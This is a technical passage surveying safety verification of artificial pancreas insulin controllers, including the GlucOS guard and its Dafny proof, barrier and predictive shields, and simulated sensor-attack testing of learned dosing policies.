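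Once the reading is within ε of the limit, no positive dose meets this condition, so the dose has to be zero. With ε = 2 mg/L in the example, the largest allowed dose at a reading of 8 mg/L falls from 775 mg to 646 mg, and at readings of 18 mg/L or more it is zero. The network check also has to cover readings up to C_safe + ε, just as the car's network has to handle readings from beyond the edge of the road.

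The induction then works as before. If the true concentration is within the limit when a dose is due, it stays within the limit until the next dose. The errors can differ from dose to dose, and they don't accumulate because each step of the proof starts again from the true concentration.

The rule can handle uncertainty about the patient in a similar way. The factor e^(−ke·t*) is always below 1, so a dose never raises the concentration by more than D/V. Using 1/V in place of m makes the rule independent of both rates, as long as doses are still at least t* apart. The rule would then also cover a dose given into a vein. In the example, without sensor error, the substitution lowers the largest dose at 8 mg/L from 775 to 600 mg.

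### Why insulin is harder

Sirman and colleagues expect their approach to work for any oral drug, and for a much wider class of systems whose response has a single peak. An insulin dose also has a single peak effect, but the peak comes after about 75 minutes, and the controller gives a dose every five minutes. When a new dose is due, the effects of about 15 earlier doses are still increasing.

Suppose glucose is 150 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers it by 40. A rule based only on current glucose and the new dose allows 2 units, which would lower glucose to 70. Five minutes later glucose has hardly moved, so the rule allows another 2 units, and then another 2. Those 6 units are enough to lower glucose by 240.

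The rule has to count insulin on board, the insulin from earlier doses that is still active. Some systems already limit it for safety, as Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020) note in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*. Let B be the insulin on board beyond the patient's basal needs, s the fall in glucose per unit, and

Q = G − s·B.

Q is where glucose will end up once the insulin already delivered has acted. In the simplest model, waiting does not change Q, because G and s·B fall together. A meal raises it, and a dose u lowers it by s·u. If every dose keeps Q at or above 70, glucose never falls below 70 either. With a sensor error of up to ε, the largest safe dose is

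u = (y − ε − 70)/s − B, or zero if this is negative.

For a reading of 150, a sensor error of up to 15, and half a unit of insulin on board, that is about 1.1 units. This is also a derivation, and it gives an invariant for the glucose floor with no time limit. But it assumes that s and B are known and that only insulin lowers glucose, which is not true of real patients.

No sensor measures B. The pump records its doses, but how fast they act varies. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* computes a range for insulin on board from uncertain patient parameters, and a proof would have to use the top of that range. More detailed models have several unmeasured quantities like this. The 2020 work on measurement-robust barriers assumes that a measurement determines the state uniquely. That doesn't hold here, because a glucose of 150 is compatible with no active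 insulin or with five units of it.

The sensitivity s is also uncertain. If a unit lowers glucose by 60 instead of 40, the 2 units in the first example take the patient from 150 to 30. A proof for a range of patients has to use the largest s in that range. If sensitivity varies by a factor of three, as it did among the virtual patients of Singh and colleagues, the least sensitive patient gets a third of the insulin that would be safe for them.

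Exercise lowers glucose without any dose, and it may begin after the insulin is in the body. *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* (2017) describes uncertainty about meals and physical activity as a major obstacle to closed-loop control. The dosing formula in *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* subtracts insulin on board and a further amount for current activity. A proof would also need a margin for exercise the patient has not started, and this margin would reduce every dose.

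Withholding vancomycin always keeps its concentration below the limit, but withholding insulin may be too late to prevent low glucose and, if continued long enough, leads to ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. A useful invariant therefore needs both an upper and a lower limit on glucose, and sensor error can make it impossible to guarantee both. Suppose the reading is 120 mg/dL and the error can be up to 40. If true glucose is 80, more than a quarter of a unit is unsafe. If it is 160 and the patient has just begun a large unannounced meal, staying below 180 may take several units right away. Unless earlier readings rule out one of these cases, no dose is safe in both, so no invariant can contain both.

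With exact readings, a safe set with both a lower and an upper glucose limit may exist. Ghosh, Saxena and Kumar (2024), in *Self-Triggered Control in Artificial Pancreas*, computed one for a linear model with three variables. Glucose in the set stays between 80 and 140 mg/dL, and from every state in it, some allowed dose keeps the patient inside for any meal within a stated bound. They also found that the controller could go three steps without a new reading. However, in the printed model, deviations nearly double at every step without control, presumably because of a misprint, so it is unclear whether the set describes a real patient.

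Singh and colleagues prove a two-sided invariant under strict conditions. With their average parameters and a resting glucose of 80 mg/dL, a patient at the floor of 70 recovers by only 0.28 mg/dL per minute, so leftover insulin must lower glucose more slowly than that. The pump can't withdraw insulin, so the controller's target for insulin action must not change faster than the body can clear insulin. Together, these conditions require the target to take more than 200 minutes to go from zero to its maximum for a meal that raises glucose by up to 3.6 mg/dL per minute. The target depends on glucose, which rises much faster than that after most meals. The theorem therefore probably does not cover the 70-gram meals in their simulations, although glucose stayed in range in those simulations. Adding the delay in insulin absorption under the skin to their model would make the conditions even stricter.

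AI agents have greatly reduced the labor of writing machine-checked proofs. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, formalized a proof of about 15,000 pages in 24 days. The remaining weakness is the patient model, because no proof can establish that a real patient's insulin sensitivity will stay within the assumed range.

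## Placing a verified guard around an unverified policy

In a Simplex architecture, an unverified network proposes doses, and a small verified program, the guard, limits them before they reach the pump. The proof covers only the guard, so the network can be any size, and its maker can retrain it without invalidating the proof.

A guard also makes it simpler to prove that the patient's glucose stays safe. A reachability tool can let the network's dose take any value the guard allows. If glucose stays safe for all those values, it stays safe with any network inside the guard.

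### How GlucOS limits the dose

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an insulin delivery system that runs on an iPhone. Its trusted core has about 5,100 lines of code and is the only part that controls the pump. The network runs outside the core, and a PID controller runs inside it. Every five minutes the core sends recent readings and doses to both, and each returns an insulin rate for the next 30 minutes.

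The guard uses the PID controller as its baseline. It adds up how much more insulin the patient has received over the past three hours than the PID controller would have given. Call this excess H, and let L be the allowance, which is three hours of background (basal) insulin. The guard then delivers

dose = PID dose + the smaller of (network's dose − PID dose) and (L − H).

For a patient who needs 1 unit an hour, L is 3 units. If the network has already added 2.4 units, it can add at most 0.6 more. A lower limit works the same way for a network that gives too little.

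The reasoning behind the allowance is that all correct algorithms deliver about the same total insulin over a full cycle of digestion, because food largely determines how much the body needs. A network that anticipates a meal gives the same insulin earlier. If no meal comes, the body's own glucose production uses up the excess over the next three hours.

This works only if the PID controller withholds basal insulin in the meantime. A malicious network can add 3 units every three hours. If the PID controller cuts its dose to zero, the total is 1 unit an hour, which is what the patient needs. With a larger allowance, the patient could get too much insulin even if the PID controller gave none.

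Glucose can still fall in the short run, because the extra insulin acts before withholding basal insulin has much effect. Suppose the network adds all 3 units at once and the PID controller withholds all basal insulin from that moment. With the two-compartment absorption model, a peak effect at 75 minutes and a fall of 40 mg/dL per unit, glucose drops by about 44 mg/dL after roughly two and a half hours. A patient who started at 110 mg/dL would reach 66. This rough calculation is not from the paper, but it shows that the allowance alone does not guarantee that glucose stays at or above 70.

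### The check on falling glucose

The PID controller relies on an estimate of the patient's insulin sensitivity, but exercise can suddenly raise the actual sensitivity. GlucOS therefore compares the change in glucose with the change it calculates from the doses, a check the researchers call the biological invariant. In the 2024 version, the core stops insulin when glucose falls 30 mg/dL per hour faster than calculated. It resumes insulin if the gap closes within two hours. Otherwise, it alerts the user and switches to manual dosing.

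Venugopalan and colleagues shortened the window from an hour to 30 minutes in their October 2025 revision of the paper. They kept the threshold at 30 mg/dL, so glucose can now fall up to 60 mg/dL per hour faster than calculated before the core stops insulin. The shorter window detects a sudden change sooner but can miss a moderate one that the old check would have caught.

In 90 days of one user's data, the check failed 9.0% of the time, and the longest continuous failure lasted 65 minutes. The researchers reviewed one week in detail and found that exercise had caused all five of that week's failures. They did not test the check in simulation, because existing simulators cannot change a patient's physiology.

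### What the Dafny proof covers

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in prover. A programmer specifies what a function may assume and what it must guarantee, and the prover checks that the guarantee always follows. No tool translates the app's language, Swift, into Dafny, so the researchers translated the critical functions by hand, line by line, and wrote unit tests for each function in both languages. An error in the translation could still leave the app different from the verified code.

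They proved 31 properties of eight functions. For example, the basal rate is never negative, never exceeds the maximum in the user's settings, and is zero when current or predicted glucose is at or below a shut-off level. The code that limits the network's doses has 25 lines, while the main dosing function of OpenAPS, an open-source insulin system, has 1,192 lines and 90 branches.

The work found nine bugs. Seven involved invalid values, such as a negative dose or a basal dose lasting zero seconds. None was in the core algorithms, and most were in peripheral code such as user settings.

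The proof also has to deal with true glucose, which the app never knows. The researchers represent it with a ghost variable, which exists only for the prover and never appears in the running program. They then assume a link between the ghost variable and the reading. The 2024 version uses the sensor manufacturer's error bounds, and the 2025 version gives a figure:

0.9 × true glucose ≤ reading ≤ 1.1 × true glucose.

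They make a similar assumption of 1% for the pump. With these assumptions, a check on readings can enforce a limit on changes in true glucose. If the readings go from M0 to M1, the paper takes the lowest possible change in true glucose to be about 0.9·M1 − 1.1·M0. When C is the change calculated from the doses, the check is

C − (0.9·M1 − 1.1·M0) ≤ 30.

For a steady reading of 200 mg/dL, the bracket is −40, because true glucose could have fallen by about 40 without any change in the reading. The check then passes only if the fall predicted from the doses is at least 10 mg/dL. Otherwise the core stops insulin for a patient at 200. This happens because the error set lets the error swing from one extreme to the other within half an hour. Limiting how fast the error can change would remove many of these false alarms.

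The paper's text has two problems, so anyone relying on this proof should examine the Dafny code. The printed formula for C, presumably because of a misprint, adds the patient's basal need to the insulin delivered instead of subtracting one from the other. For a patient who needs and receives 1 unit an hour, with a sensitivity of 40 mg/dL per unit, the formula gives a rise of 40 mg/dL in half an hour instead of no change. The paper also describes the proof as showing that a failed check implies a real mismatch, but safety requires the converse, that every real mismatch makes the check fail.

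The 10% bound is also much tighter than regulators require. A sensor can meet the FDA's criteria even if almost 30% of its readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL are off by more than 15%.

The proof shows that the code limits doses as intended, but not that true glucose stays above 70, so the patient's safety still depends on the PID controller. Kushner, Bortz and colleagues analyzed a different PID controller with standard settings and could rule out hypoglycemia for only 2 of 44 patients.

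### Results in simulation and in use

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the dose limits on 21 virtual patients. The table gives average time in range for a network that works properly:

| Virtual patients | Network alone | Network with guard | PID alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.44% | 86.84% | 82.48% |
| Children | 86.6% | 85.42% | 77.31% |
| Adolescents | 85.23% | 82.38% | 81.98% |
| Adults | 93.49% | 92.88% | 88.25% |

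The guard kept most of the network's advantage in adults and children but almost none of it in adolescents.

The researchers then multiplied the network's doses by ten. Without the guard, time in range fell from 88.44% to 0%, and the virtual patients spent all their time below 70 mg/dL. With the guard, time in range was 78.22%. The researchers do not report how much of the remaining 21.78% was low glucose, the main danger after an overdose. They also tested only extreme attacks. A subtler attack could leave the network's allowance unused until glucose is already falling, then use all of it.

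Six of the seven people in the real-world study used only the app's alerts for approaching hypoglycemia. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6% over two months. The seventh person used the full system. In one week with the network, his time in range was 97.2%, compared with 96.3% under the PID controller, and he had no hypoglycemia. The core overrode the network 27.1% of the time, using the PID controller's command instead. By July 2025 he had replaced the network with a rule-based model. One week in one person whose control was already excellent is evidence that the system can run in daily life, but almost no evidence about rare failures.

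### When the guard and the policy share a sensor

The 2024 paper explicitly excludes tampered sensors from its threat model. The 2025 version also assumes that nobody attacks the sensor, but it allows for ordinary measurement error within the 10% bound. Large errors can occur without an attack, since Niu and Lam list noise, lost signals, miscalibration and pressure on the sensor among unintended failures. *On the Security of RL-based Artificial Pancreas Systems* found that learned insulin controllers were vulnerable to both complete sensor failure and subtle, prolonged changes in the readings.

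When readings are missing, GlucOS switches from the network to the PID controller, interpolates across gaps of up to about 30 minutes, and changes to manual dosing if the gap lasts longer. A wrong reading is more dangerous because it shifts the network's and the PID controller's doses in the same direction. If the reading is too high, the guard measures the network's excess from a baseline that is also too high.

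Suppose a sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high, so the PID controller, which targets 110, holds true glucose at 70. If the network then uses its full allowance of 3 units, by the rough calculation above true glucose falls by 44 mg/dL to 26, while the sensor never reads below 66.

The check on falling glucose does not help here. A constant error b appears in both readings and cancels:

(G1 + b) − (G0 + b) = G1 − G0.

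The fall also matches the one predicted from the doses, so the core detects nothing unusual. A slow drift of a few mg/dL per half hour would not cancel completely, but it is far below the threshold.

Some dose limits hold whatever the glucose reading is, which answers this objection. In GlucOS, these include the maximum basal rate and the minimum gap of 4.2 minutes between small automatic boluses. Sensor error cannot break these limits, so a proof can use them without assuming a bound on that error.

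How much fixed limits protect the patient depends on their values and on the patient's insulin needs and sensitivity. If the maximum rate is 3 units an hour and the patient needs 1, a faulty sensor can cause an excess of 2 units an hour. At a sensitivity of 40 mg/dL per unit, each hour of that excess eventually lowers glucose by 80 mg/dL. If the same patient starts a night without food at 110 mg/dL, 1 unit beyond basal needs is enough to lower glucose to 70. A large meal may need 15 units, so a fixed limit that allows the meal dose is too high to protect the patient overnight.

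One solution is to raise the limit only when the patient announces a meal, because a faulty sensor cannot generate an announcement, but the system would then no longer be fully closed-loop. Another is to require a fingerstick or a reading from a second sensor before large doses. The guard could also run an anomaly detector like that of Tosun and colleagues, although it might miss a bias that grows slowly enough.

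### Guards based on patient models and forecasts

Other guards predict what a dose will do to the patient. *Safe Glucose Regulation in Artificial Pancreas Systems via Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses barrier functions to handle meals and denial-of-service attacks, which interrupt communication. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, uses a neural forecast as a predictive shield. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, from November 2025, adds conformal calibration to such a forecast, in a controller named TSODE. All the results below come from simulation:

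| Guard | Assumption about readings | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlucOS, 2025 version | Within 10% of true glucose | 86.84% in range with a sound network, 78.22% with tenfold doses | Worst-case, but only for the code |
| Barrier layer on a PID controller, tested by Singh and colleagues | Exact, unless the designer adds a margin | 96.92% and 98.50% in range for two virtual patients | Worst-case if the patient model is right |
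| Predictive shield | Any error stays within the forecast margin | Time in range up by as much as 14.15 percentage points | Statistical |
| Conformal gate in TSODE | New forecast errors resemble earlier ones | 87.9% in range, 6.1% below 70 mg/dL | Statistical |

The patients, meals and controllers differ, so the figures do not show which guard is best.

### Barrier filters

A barrier filter replaces the policy's dose with the closest dose that satisfies a barrier condition. The obvious barrier for insulin, h = G − 70, is awkward because a new dose does not immediately change glucose or even its rate of change. The dose first appears in the third derivative of glucose in the minimal model, and in the fifth if the model adds two absorption compartments.

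Q, defined earlier as glucose minus the expected effect of insulin on board, avoids this delay because a new dose lowers it immediately. The largest safe dose derived from Q can serve as the filter's limit. For a reading of 150 mg/dL, an error of up to 15 mg/dL, and 0.5 units on board, that limit was about 1.1 units, so the filter would reduce a proposed dose of 2 units to 1.1 and leave a dose of 0.8 units unchanged.

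Because the guard doses for the lowest glucose that the reading allows, it also answers the shared-sensor objection for errors within the bound. The glucose floor then holds for every policy and every such error, under the same assumptions about the patient as before. But a larger margin reduces every correction. If the error can be up to 40 mg/dL, the limit falls to half a unit at a reading of 150 and to zero at 130.

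When a reading is missing, a filter can reuse the last one and widen its error bound. If glucose can change by at most 2 mg/dL per minute and readings arrive every five minutes, each missed reading adds 10 mg/dL to the bound. After a few missed readings, the filter allows almost no insulin beyond basal needs.

Singh and colleagues compared their own controller with a PID controller that had a predictive barrier layer. They simulated three days with ten unannounced meals, first in an average patient and then in one with three times the insulin sensitivity. Peak glucose was 193 and 185 mg/dL, respectively. They argue that barrier methods need an accurate patient model. Their results do not show this weakness, but neither patient went below 80 mg/dL, so the barrier at 70 may never have had to act. The comparison also did not test sensor error.

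### Predictive shielding

In the diabetes testbed, a policy recommends boluses and meals while the basal rate stays fixed. The researchers trained each policy on one virtual patient and tested it on nine others. Without the shield, time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower in the new patients for seven of the eight training algorithms. (The eighth did badly in both groups.)

The shield's rules depend on the glucose reading. Below 60 mg/dL, it blocks all insulin and gives rescue carbohydrates. At 80 or above, it penalizes any dose whose forecast falls below 80. Between 60 and 80, the researchers turned the forecast check off because small amounts of noise had made it recommend carbohydrates repeatedly. If the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high, this unchecked zone covers true glucose from 40 to 60, and the rescue rule does not act until true glucose is below 40.

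The largest gains, 14.15 and 13.54 percentage points, were in type 2 diabetes with a pump. In type 1 diabetes, the eight algorithms in the results table gained an average of 4.5 points. The paper gives an average of 6.08, close to the average for the six algorithms that improved. A simpler shield based on fixed rules often made control worse. Its correction doses overshot, the resulting lows triggered meal recommendations, and glucose began to swing.

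The guarantee depends on how reliable the forecast is. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds true glucose by more than ε over the horizon. If the shield allows only doses whose forecast stays above 70 + ε mg/dL, then by the theorem, glucose stays above 70 mg/dL with probability at least 1 − α. A threshold of 80 mg/dL corresponds to an ε of 10 mg/dL.

The theorem is weaker than it looks because a low overall chance of harm does not imply a low chance of harm once the shield has approved a dose. Suppose every available dose would cause hypoglycemia and the forecast detects this 99 times out of 100. The shield approves a dose in the remaining case, so the overall chance of harm is 1%, but every dose it approves causes harm. The actual shield also makes risky doses less likely to be chosen but never rules them out.

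The theorem compares the forecast with true glucose, so sensor error counts toward the same 10 mg/dL limit. A sensor that raises the forecast by 20 mg/dL breaks the assumption by itself. In the simulator, the forecast's root-mean-square error over two hours was only 4.4 mg/dL. The networks that Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton trained had errors of about 46 mg/dL at one hour, which suggests that real patients would be much harder to forecast.

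### Conformal safety filters

TSODE computes a dose every three minutes and checks it against a 30-minute forecast. A weighted average of the forecast must be at least 120 mg/dL, and glucose must not be falling faster than 0.3 mg/dL per minute. Both tests include a margin for forecast error, which conformal calibration sets from earlier errors. If a dose fails, the program searches for the largest smaller dose that passes.

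The two tests have a combined error budget of 2%, which would allow nearly ten errors a day at 480 decisions a day. The 2% figure is valid only if new forecast errors resemble earlier ones, and they may not when a sensor is failing or the day is unusual.

TSODE kept three virtual adults in range 87.9% of the time over 14 days, but they spent 6.1% of the time, or almost an hour and a half a day, below 70 mg/dL. That is above the American Diabetes Association's recommended limit of 4% but well below the 16% average for the PID controller in the same study.

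Two features of the gate could explain the lows. The forecast ends after 30 minutes, well before insulin has its peak effect. The program also bypasses the gate when glucose is high and rising, so it can respond to meals. A sensor error that looks like a meal would therefore switch off the forecast check just when the policy is likely to propose a large dose. Fixed limits on insulin on board would still apply.

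The printed test for falling glucose also adds the error margin to the forecast slope instead of subtracting it. With a forecast slope of −0.8 mg/dL per minute and a margin of 0.6, the correct worst case is −1.4, which fails, but the printed formula gives −0.2, which passes. A less accurate forecast would therefore make the test easier to pass.

Even with the correct sign, calibration against later sensor readings cannot detect a constant sensor error. A sensor that reads 40 mg/dL too high raises the forecasts and the later readings by about the same amount, so the forecast errors look small and the margin stays narrow. Calibrating against fingersticks would reveal the bias, but the gate needs 80 comparisons before it can use its conformal margins. At four fingersticks a day, that would take 20 days, twice the life of a ten-day sensor.

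## Testing a controller with simulated sensor attacks

An attack test runs a controller in a simulator and searches for errors that, when added to the glucose readings, harm the virtual patient. The test only requires running the system, so it works for a policy as large as RL4BG, a predictor with an optimizer, or a network inside a guard.

### How a test is built

The tester chooses a simulator, a group of virtual patients, a set of allowed errors, a search method and a measure of failure. At each step, the simulator computes true glucose, the test adds an error to it, the controller uses the altered readings to choose a dose, and the simulator advances five minutes. After the run, the test records the harm, and the search method may use that result to choose the errors for the next run.

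A test of a certificate should use the same set of sensor errors that the certificate covers. If the certificate covers errors up to 20 mg/dL, a failure at an error of 60 mg/dL does not disprove it. Some tests require altered readings to be plausible instead of limiting their error. The threat model in *ROAST* (2026), for example, keeps altered values within feasible ranges for the human body and requires a false heart rate to fit the patient's other measurements. For glucose, plausibility is a much looser limit than a 20 mg/dL error bound, because a reading of 250 mg/dL is plausible even when true glucose is 60 mg/dL.

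Testers measure harm as a change in dose, forecast or true glucose. Only the change in true glucose tests the safety claim directly, because the same extra dose can be harmless or dangerous, and a wrong forecast may not change the dose if a dose limit already applies.

### Random faults

The simplest search picks errors without looking at earlier results. *KnowSafe* used this approach on two controllers without neural networks, OpenAPS and a basal-bolus algorithm. Each of 20 virtual patients went through 882 runs, one for each combination of 3 start times, 3 durations, 7 starting glucose levels and 14 faults. That makes 17,640 runs of 12.5 hours each, or about 25 years of simulated time. The patients did not eat or exercise.

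Half of the faults altered the controller's glucose value and half altered its insulin command. The glucose faults raised or lowered the value by 32 or 64 mg/dL, set it to 175 or 80 mg/dL, or repeated an old value. A run counted as hazardous if true glucose ever went below 70 or above 180 mg/dL. 6,545 runs (37%) were hazardous, and the lowest glucose was about 20 mg/dL.

The 37% includes high glucose and faults in the insulin command, so it does not measure how often a sensor that reads too high causes hypoglycemia. As a rough estimate from the steady-level formula, a controller that holds its readings at 120 would leave true glucose at 88 under a lasting error of +32, and at 56 under +64.

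The researchers then repeated the hazardous runs with a safety engine that predicts hazards and corrects the dose. It kept glucose in range in 92.8% of them. Glucose went below 70 in 44 runs and never below 54. However, the researchers assumed that the engine received correct readings even when the controller did not. The result therefore provides little evidence about how the engine would perform in a system whose only sensor is wrong.

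### Gradient search and learned adversaries

When the controller is a network, a tester can calculate how a small change in each reading would change the harm. This set of slopes is the gradient. The fast gradient sign method gives every error its largest allowed size, in the direction that increases the harm:

e = b · sign(∂H/∂e),

where H is the harm and b the error bound. Stronger versions take many small steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and bring any error that exceeds the bound back inside it.

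Whether the method finds the worst case depends on the choice of H. In the earlier loop, the controller corrects half of what it reads, one half-hour step late, with errors of up to 10 mg/dL. Independent random errors, spread evenly over that range, typically move glucose by 4 or 5 mg/dL. If H is the next dose, the method always chooses an error of +10 mg/dL, because a higher reading means more insulin. Glucose then falls by 12.5 mg/dL before settling 10 mg/dL below the target. If H is the fall in glucose several hours later, the method finds the switching pattern that lowers glucose by almost 17 mg/dL, the true worst case.

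One step is enough here only because the loop is linear. With a ReLU network, the gradient can be zero at the point where the attack starts. Suppose a policy gives no insulin up to 130 mg/dL and 1 unit for every 10 mg/dL above that. At a true glucose of 125 mg/dL, the gradient is zero, so the method has no direction to follow, although a sensor error of +10 mg/dL would produce a dose of half a unit. Starting the search from many random errors helps.

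To calculate the gradient of later glucose, the tester also has to differentiate the patient model. If the simulator does not allow this, the tester can rerun the simulation with one error changed at a time, which takes 96 extra runs for eight hours of readings.

*Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) tested learned safety monitors for insulin systems with both random noise and the fast gradient sign method. The monitors judge whether a situation is unsafe, and the paper measured errors in their output instead of doses or glucose. Monitors trained with medical knowledge had up to 54.2% less "robustness error" on average.

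A tester can also train the adversary with reinforcement learning. The controller stays fixed, while the adversary observes the patient's true state, picks a sensor error within the bound and is rewarded when glucose falls. A trained adversary can respond to what happens during a run, for example by raising the readings only when a lot of insulin is already active. But training can fail, so if the adversary finds no harmful errors, the controller may be safe or the adversary may be poorly trained.

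### Falsification with a robustness score

Falsification is a search for a run that violates a written property. A plain yes or no gives the search little guidance, because a run that reached 71 mg/dL and one that never went below 130 both pass. A robustness score measures how close a run came to a violation. It is positive when the property holds and negative when it fails, and its size is how far the whole glucose curve could move without changing the outcome. For a floor of 70 mg/dL, the score is

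ρ = the lowest value of G(t) − 70 during the run.

A run with a low of 75 scores 5, and one with a low of 62 scores −8.

The score also works for properties about duration. Suppose glucose must never stay at or below 70 for 150 minutes. The score is then the smallest value, across all 150-minute windows, of the window's highest glucose minus 70. If glucose peaked at 85 in one window and at least that high in every other, the score is 15.

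A general optimization method then searches for sensor errors that lower the score. Simulated annealing changes the errors a little at a time, keeps changes that lower the score, and sometimes accepts a worse result so that it doesn't get stuck in a local minimum. The cross-entropy method draws many runs at random, keeps those with the lowest scores, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them. Neither method requires knowledge of how the controller or the simulator works internally.

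Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas*, applied the falsification tool S-TaLiRo to a PID controller for overnight use. The controller had a target of 100 mg/dL, and the patient was a Dalla Man model. The tool could choose a dinner of 50 to 150 grams of carbohydrate, a snack of up to 40 grams, the time and size of the insulin doses for both, and a separate sensor error of up to 20 mg/dL for every reading. That gave it about 130 numbers to adjust. It ran random sampling, simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method in parallel:

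| Property of true glucose (mg/dL) | Result | Most extreme run | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never below 70 | No violation found | Low of about 75 | 3,200 seconds |
| Never above 350 | Violated | Peak of 472 | Under 5 seconds |
| No insulin at or below 90 | Violated | Not stated | About 90 seconds |
| At most 200 around wake-up | No violation found | 180 | 3,500 seconds |
| Never above 240 for three hours | Violated | Not stated | 3 seconds |
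| Never at or below 70 for 150 minutes | No violation found | At or below 85 for 150 minutes | 3,550 seconds |

The violations are strong evidence because anyone with the model can replay them. The searches that found nothing are much weaker evidence. In all three, random sampling produced the most extreme run, which suggests that the guided methods made little progress because they had so many numbers to adjust. Random sampling almost never produces a lasting sensor error. If each error is equally likely to be anywhere from −20 to +20, the chance that all twelve in a given hour are above +10 is about 1 in 17 million.

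A lasting sensor error is the obvious danger for this controller. With a target of 100, a constant error of +20 would by itself bring true glucose down to 80, and a dip after a snack could take it lower. One way to make a lasting bias easy to find is to search over fewer errors that change more slowly. Using one value per hour, for example, reduces the number of error values from 125 to about ten.

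The printed range for meal insulin would also make low glucose unlikely. It goes up to 0.01 units per gram, or 1.5 units for a dinner with 150 grams of carbohydrate, while a typical dose for a large meal is about 15 units. The range may be a misprint. If it isn't, the test left out patients who take too much insulin for dinner, and the small doses easily explain the peak of 472 mg/dL.

Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that such searches usually have very weak mathematical guarantees, and they present the controller only as an illustration. They suggest using the most extreme run to state what the controller cannot do when a search finds no violation. Here, the run in which glucose fell to about 75 disproves any claim that it stays above 80.

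*Model-Based In-Silico Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms*, by Sankaranarayanan, Cameron and colleagues, uses the same tool to test a PID controller and a system that stops the pump when it predicts low glucose. The pump-shutoff system sometimes resumed insulin while glucose was low and sometimes stopped it while glucose was high. These failures are defined by true glucose and the pump's action, so they show bad decisions but not how far glucose then moved. The researchers describe millions of simulated meal and insulin patterns as exhaustive, but a finite number of runs can't test every meal in a continuous range.

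### RL4BG with a failing sensor

Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2024), in *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, tested RL4BG with a simulated complete sensor failure and with small, prolonged errors. They concluded that such controllers "may be vulnerable" to abnormal readings. The 2026 update, *On the Security of RL-based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, drops the "may". Both versions call for training that makes policies robust to such errors.

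According to Niu and Lam, readings at the sensor's maximum of 400 mg/dL led to hypoglycemic failure in over 40% of cases within a few hours. For a patient at 120 mg/dL, a reading of 400 is an error of 280, far more than a certificate would be likely to cover. The result is a good reason to detect a sensor stuck at its maximum, but it would not contradict a certificate that covers errors of up to 20 mg/dL.

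Niu and Lam also report that errors of only ±1 mg/dL could cause disproportionate harm over time. This is hard to reconcile with RL4BG's good results under ordinary simulated sensor noise. If a controller holds its readings at a target, a constant error of +1 mg/dL should lower steady glucose by only about 1 mg/dL. Such small errors could cause serious harm only if the policy's dose changed very sharply between nearly identical histories and the errors followed a pattern that random noise rarely produces. That is possible in a network with 96 inputs, and Niu and Lam list access to the model's weights as a requirement, which suggests a targeted search. But "disproportionate" is not a measurement, so judging the finding requires each patient's rate of hypoglycemia with and without the error.

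If the ±1 result holds up, it matters more for certification than the stuck-sensor result, because every realistic error set includes errors of that size.

### Attacks on glucose forecasts

Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, tested a recurrent network that forecasts glucose. They used recorded data from six people with type 1 diabetes, with about 2,500 test readings for each. They searched for replacement sensor readings that would make the network forecast high glucose for someone whose glucose was normal or low. The search had no access to the network's structure or weights.

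The replacement readings had to be between 125 and 499 mg/dL when the person was fasting and between 180 and 499 after a meal. Success rates varied widely between people:

| Actual glucose and situation | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal, after a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low, fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low, after a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

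These errors are so large that someone at 65 mg/dL after a meal would have a reading at least 115 mg/dL too high. The altered readings were already in the high range, so a forecaster that repeated the latest reading would fail every time. The attack's high success rate therefore mostly shows that the network follows its input, as an accurate forecaster must. A test that limited each error to, say, 20 mg/dL and measured how much the network amplified it would reveal more.

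Elnawawy and colleagues warn of a fatal insulin overdose, but they measured only the attack's effect on the forecast. They did not calculate a dose or simulate the patient's response.

A follow-up by Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), *Learning from the Good Ones*, extended the test to 12 people and gave each altered forecast a risk score:

risk = S × (change in forecast)².

S is 64 when the forecast goes from low to high, 32 when it goes from normal to high, and smaller for other changes. Moving a forecast from 90 mg/dL (normal) to 210 mg/dL (high) scores 32 × 120² = 460,800. The researchers chose these weights without medical specialists. They list this as a limitation, along with using only one attack method and one case study.

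They classed three of the 12 people as less vulnerable and nine as more vulnerable. Two of those three had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal readings in their group of six. The researchers then trained detectors on only the three less vulnerable people, without changing the forecasting network. For one simple detector, the share of altered readings it caught rose by 27.5% compared with training on everyone, while its precision fell by 5%.

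Smaller errors can also distort a forecast. Niu and Lam describe a 2021 experiment by Kashyap and colleagues in which random changes to the inputs shifted forecasts by 10 to 20 mg/dL. A targeted search could find a small harmful change in as little as 60 milliseconds. At that speed, a tester could search 5,000 recorded histories in five minutes, so testers have little reason to rely on random noise alone when testing a predictor. This experiment also measured the harm to the forecast.

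### What a pass means

Suppose a controller gets through n independent random runs without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If none of 17,640 runs fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.017%. That would be a good result, but if each run represents one night, it still allows up to 17 failures a night among 100,000 users. One failure in the same n runs would raise the limit to about 4.7/n. If the developer then fixes the controller, the new version needs a fresh set of runs, because the fix may work only for the failure already found.

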